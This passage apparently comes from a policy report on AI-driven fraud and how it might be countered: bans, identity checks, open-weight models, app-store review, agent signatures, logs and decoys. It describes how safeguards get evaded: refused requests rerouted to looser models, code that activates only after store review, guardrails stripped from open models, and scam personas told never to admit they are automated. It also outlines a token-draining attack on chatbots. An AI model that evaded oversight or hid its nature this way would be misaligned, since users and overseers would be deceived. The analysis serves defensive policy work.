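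Some bans were mistakes. Users appealed against 398,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them, about one in ten. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because some honest users will not have appealed. Losing a chatbot is usually less harmful than losing all one's mail to a mistaken fraud order, but a small firm that has built its product on Claude could lose its business just as suddenly.

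The best evidence on how long a ban lasts comes from outside fraud. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to its models. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a model with looser rules. Before releasing an update, the developer ran a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. A fraudster could use the same software to find the most permissive provider for each message.

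The dating studio also bought its access through resellers in China, which rotate many accounts. A reseller could find out who its customers are, but it profits from not checking.

### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks could slow a banned customer's return. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company now asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic rejects photocopies and screenshots, so a forged passport image like those the Cambodian group made would not be enough.

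The checks apply only to "a few use cases", and Anthropic has not said how many users will face them, according to ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Fraudsters also have ways round them:

- They can buy an identity. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) included a case on services that create synthetic ones.
- They can pay a real person to pass the check. The dating studio was already paying people to appear on video.
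- They can steal an honest customer's access. An extortion gang used one stolen API key, the password that lets a company's software call a model, for about three weeks.

Honest users' main objection is privacy. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic says it uses them only to confirm identity and not to train its models. Biometric Update reported that the chat service Discord dropped its plan for age checks through Persona and apologised for not explaining its tests to users.

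If every provider had to check its customers, fraudsters could not choose one that doesn't. But such rules would favour the largest companies, which can afford identity vendors and teams of investigators. A start-up that asked for passports might lose honest customers before it stopped any fraud.

### Models that nobody can switch off

A fraudster can avoid the model provider by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computer or a rented one. The developer then has no account to close and receives no copy of the conversations. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove the model's safety guardrails. If the developer took the model off its website, anyone who had already downloaded it could still use it.

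Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system ran on a local model, so the ban ended the consultant's development work with Claude but did not shut down the system.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

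The lag between open-weight and closed models gives little protection against fraud, because fraudsters do not need the newest model. Open-weight models were among the most successful sellers in Megan Squire's furniture test, and the agent in the week-long texting trial ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. Even if open-weight models were ten months behind today, they would match closed models released about a year after the ones used in that trial.

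But the dating studio bought resold access to Claude, so some fraudsters still seem to think a closed model is worth the extra cost and risk, and bans can hinder them.

The companies that rent out computers are the remaining point of control. They know who pays and how much computing the customer uses, but they would have to inspect customers' private data to learn that a machine was running a scam. A government could instead restrict the models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla, which supports open models, gives examples of uses that a ban could end, such as a model that diagnoses cassava disease on East African farmers' phones without needing a signal. A ban would also do nothing about copies already abroad.

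### Apps, numbers and payments

Apple and Google review apps before they sell them, and the dating studio designed its software to pass. One component switched on only during the review. The studio also varied the code of its apps so that the stores' similarity checks would not link them. The studio could change the payment page from its own server, so it could hide an outside payment processor during review and restore it afterwards.

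The stores could counter this by retesting apps after approval from undisclosed ordinary accounts. That would cost them money, and any added false alarms would slow down honest developers. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the names of the studio's publishers, which are more useful than a list of apps because the studio could easily rename an app.

The studio had little need for telephone numbers because dating apps brought it customers, but a scam that phones its victims does need them. Telephone companies look for floods of very short calls, so they would find it harder to spot an AI agent that talks for ten minutes and varies its words, as an ordinary call centre does. Caller ID signing helps little against a swindler who rents a number properly. Checks on who rents numbers would do more, but would put the same burden on small companies as checks on AI customers. Varied wording also makes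 scam emails harder to detect, though email providers can still look for reused links and payment accounts.

AI-run fraud may get around payment rules that depend on the size of the loss by stealing small amounts. British banks can deduct up to £100 from each refund, so a buyer who loses a $35 delivery fee may get nothing back, and the bank saves little by preventing the fraud. Australia's proposed automatic refunds for losses under A$3,000 would give companies a stronger reason to stop small thefts.

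The receiving bank is best placed to detect such a scam because it can see hundreds of strangers paying a month-old account, while a single $35 payment would not look odd to a victim's bank. It could hold the money until the account holder shows proof of delivery, though this would sometimes delay payments to honest people, such as someone selling the contents of a house. A fraudster could respond by spreading payments over more accounts, each of which costs money to obtain.

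### Should agents carry identification?

Several proposals would let a website or shop check which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. They usually rely on digital signatures, as with telephone calls. The agent's operator registers a key, the agent signs each request, and the website looks up the key to check the signature.

Payment companies have gone furthest, though mainly to help honest customers' agents shop:

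- Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It gives an agent a substitute for the card number that works only within limits the customer has set.
- Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations. The customer signs a "mandate" that records what the agent may buy.
- Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. The agent signs its request so that a shop can tell it from an unknown bot.

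All three are voluntary, and a shop has to add the checks before they protect anyone. They mainly stop a stranger's agent from posing as the customer's. They do much less when a customer is deceived into paying, and a signed mandate could even make it harder for that customer to get a refund. American banks are required to refund only unauthorised transfers, and the mandate would be evidence that the customer authorised the payment.

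The bills in Congress would set largely voluntary standards for identifying agents and have independent bodies vet the companies that sell them. Large companies could absorb the cost of vetting more easily than new ones, and might help to write the tests. Vetting could also have the same problem as the FCC's register of telephone companies, where the agency had to query thousands of filings.

The simplest way for a swindler to get around signed identities is to claim that the agent is a person. The dating studio told its personas never to reveal that they were automated. A website cannot easily tell an unsigned agent from a person typing, so to keep unsigned agents out it would have to ask its human visitors to prove they are human. Signed identities are more useful for finding out who runs an agent that has made false promises without its owner's knowledge, as in the furniture shop example.

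### Who keeps the records?

Activity logs would also help most in such cases. FTC Chairman Ferguson has stressed their value, but the FTC has no rule on what an agent's operator must record. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. An agent that sells furniture or chats on a dating app would normally fall outside that class.

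Fraudsters can delete their own logs, so the provider's copy is more useful. Anthropic could count the dating network's personas and messages because it had records of them. The virology platform avoided leaving such records by sending its users' requests through a "zero data retention" service, under which the provider does not store the content.

Honest businesses also use such services, for example to protect medical or legal files, and banning the services would put those files at risk. A narrower rule could make providers keep records of each customer's identity and volume of use, but not the content. Those records would have shown the size of the dating network, though not what its personas were saying.

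### AI on the victim's side

AI can also help people recognise a scam. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The comparison doesn't measure harm, and one scammer can write to hundreds of people. Also, someone who asks ChatGPT about a message already suspects it.

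Decoys do not depend on victims becoming suspicious. Satyam and colleagues cite a system that used AI to answer real scammers in more than 2,600 email conversations. About 32% of the conversations that ran long enough produced useful details, such as the account where the scammer wanted money sent, after about ten turns on average. This is good evidence that decoys can gather information, but the figures do not show how many accounts banks then closed or whether victims lost less.

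Satyam and colleagues used these results to set up their simulation of AI scammers and decoys. Scammers began to lose money once decoys made up 55% to 60% of their contacts. As decoys rose from 5% to 80% of contacts, the share of decoys that obtained account details fell from 39.4% to 3.5%, because scammers grew suspicious and left early. Scammers who reached a real victim still got paid about half the time over most of that range.

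Because decoys always answer, they could make up 55% of a caller's conversations while being a small share of the numbers dialled. In the earlier robocall example, a million calls led to 5,000 conversations with real people. About 6,100 decoys would make up 55% of conversations, so about six in every thousand numbers dialled would have to be decoys. If the caller dialled numbers from the Do Not Call Registry, which has about 258 million, defenders would need roughly 1.6 million decoys among them, about 16 times as many as Altwlkany and colleagues used in their robocall study.

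The threshold is probably too low for automated scammers. The model subtracts 5 points for each turn a scammer spends on a decoy and awards 100 for a successful payment, so ten wasted turns cancel out half a payment. In Squire's test, a whole conversation cost a tiny fraction of one payment, so an automated scammer could remain profitable against many more decoys.

Defenders could also make the scammer's AI waste money on computing. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested this on a small open-weight model. The defender asks the scam bot for some difficult mathematics, then tells it to find the flaws in its answer and start again. A normal reply used about 536 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text. Fifty rounds of this used 1.33 million, because the bot had to reread the growing conversation each time.

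Simply asking the bot to continue for 50 rounds produced most of that effect, using 1.31 million tokens. The specialised requests used fewer tokens than the simple one against the two kinds of multi-agent system, but they took longer to process. The single-agent version kept a graphics card busy for 98 minutes, compared with 17 for the simple request. If renting the card cost 50 cents an hour, a figure chosen for illustration, 98 minutes would cost about 80 cents, and one $35 theft would pay for more than 40 such conversations.

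A scammer could also end conversations early. After five rounds the bot had used only about 7,000 tokens, 0.5% of the total, and Squire's simulated buyers usually paid sooner than that. Xing and colleagues did not test their system on real scammers. They limited its time and tokens and designed it to stop if the other party may be legitimate. Someone else could leave out those safeguards and send the same requests to an honest shop's sales agent.
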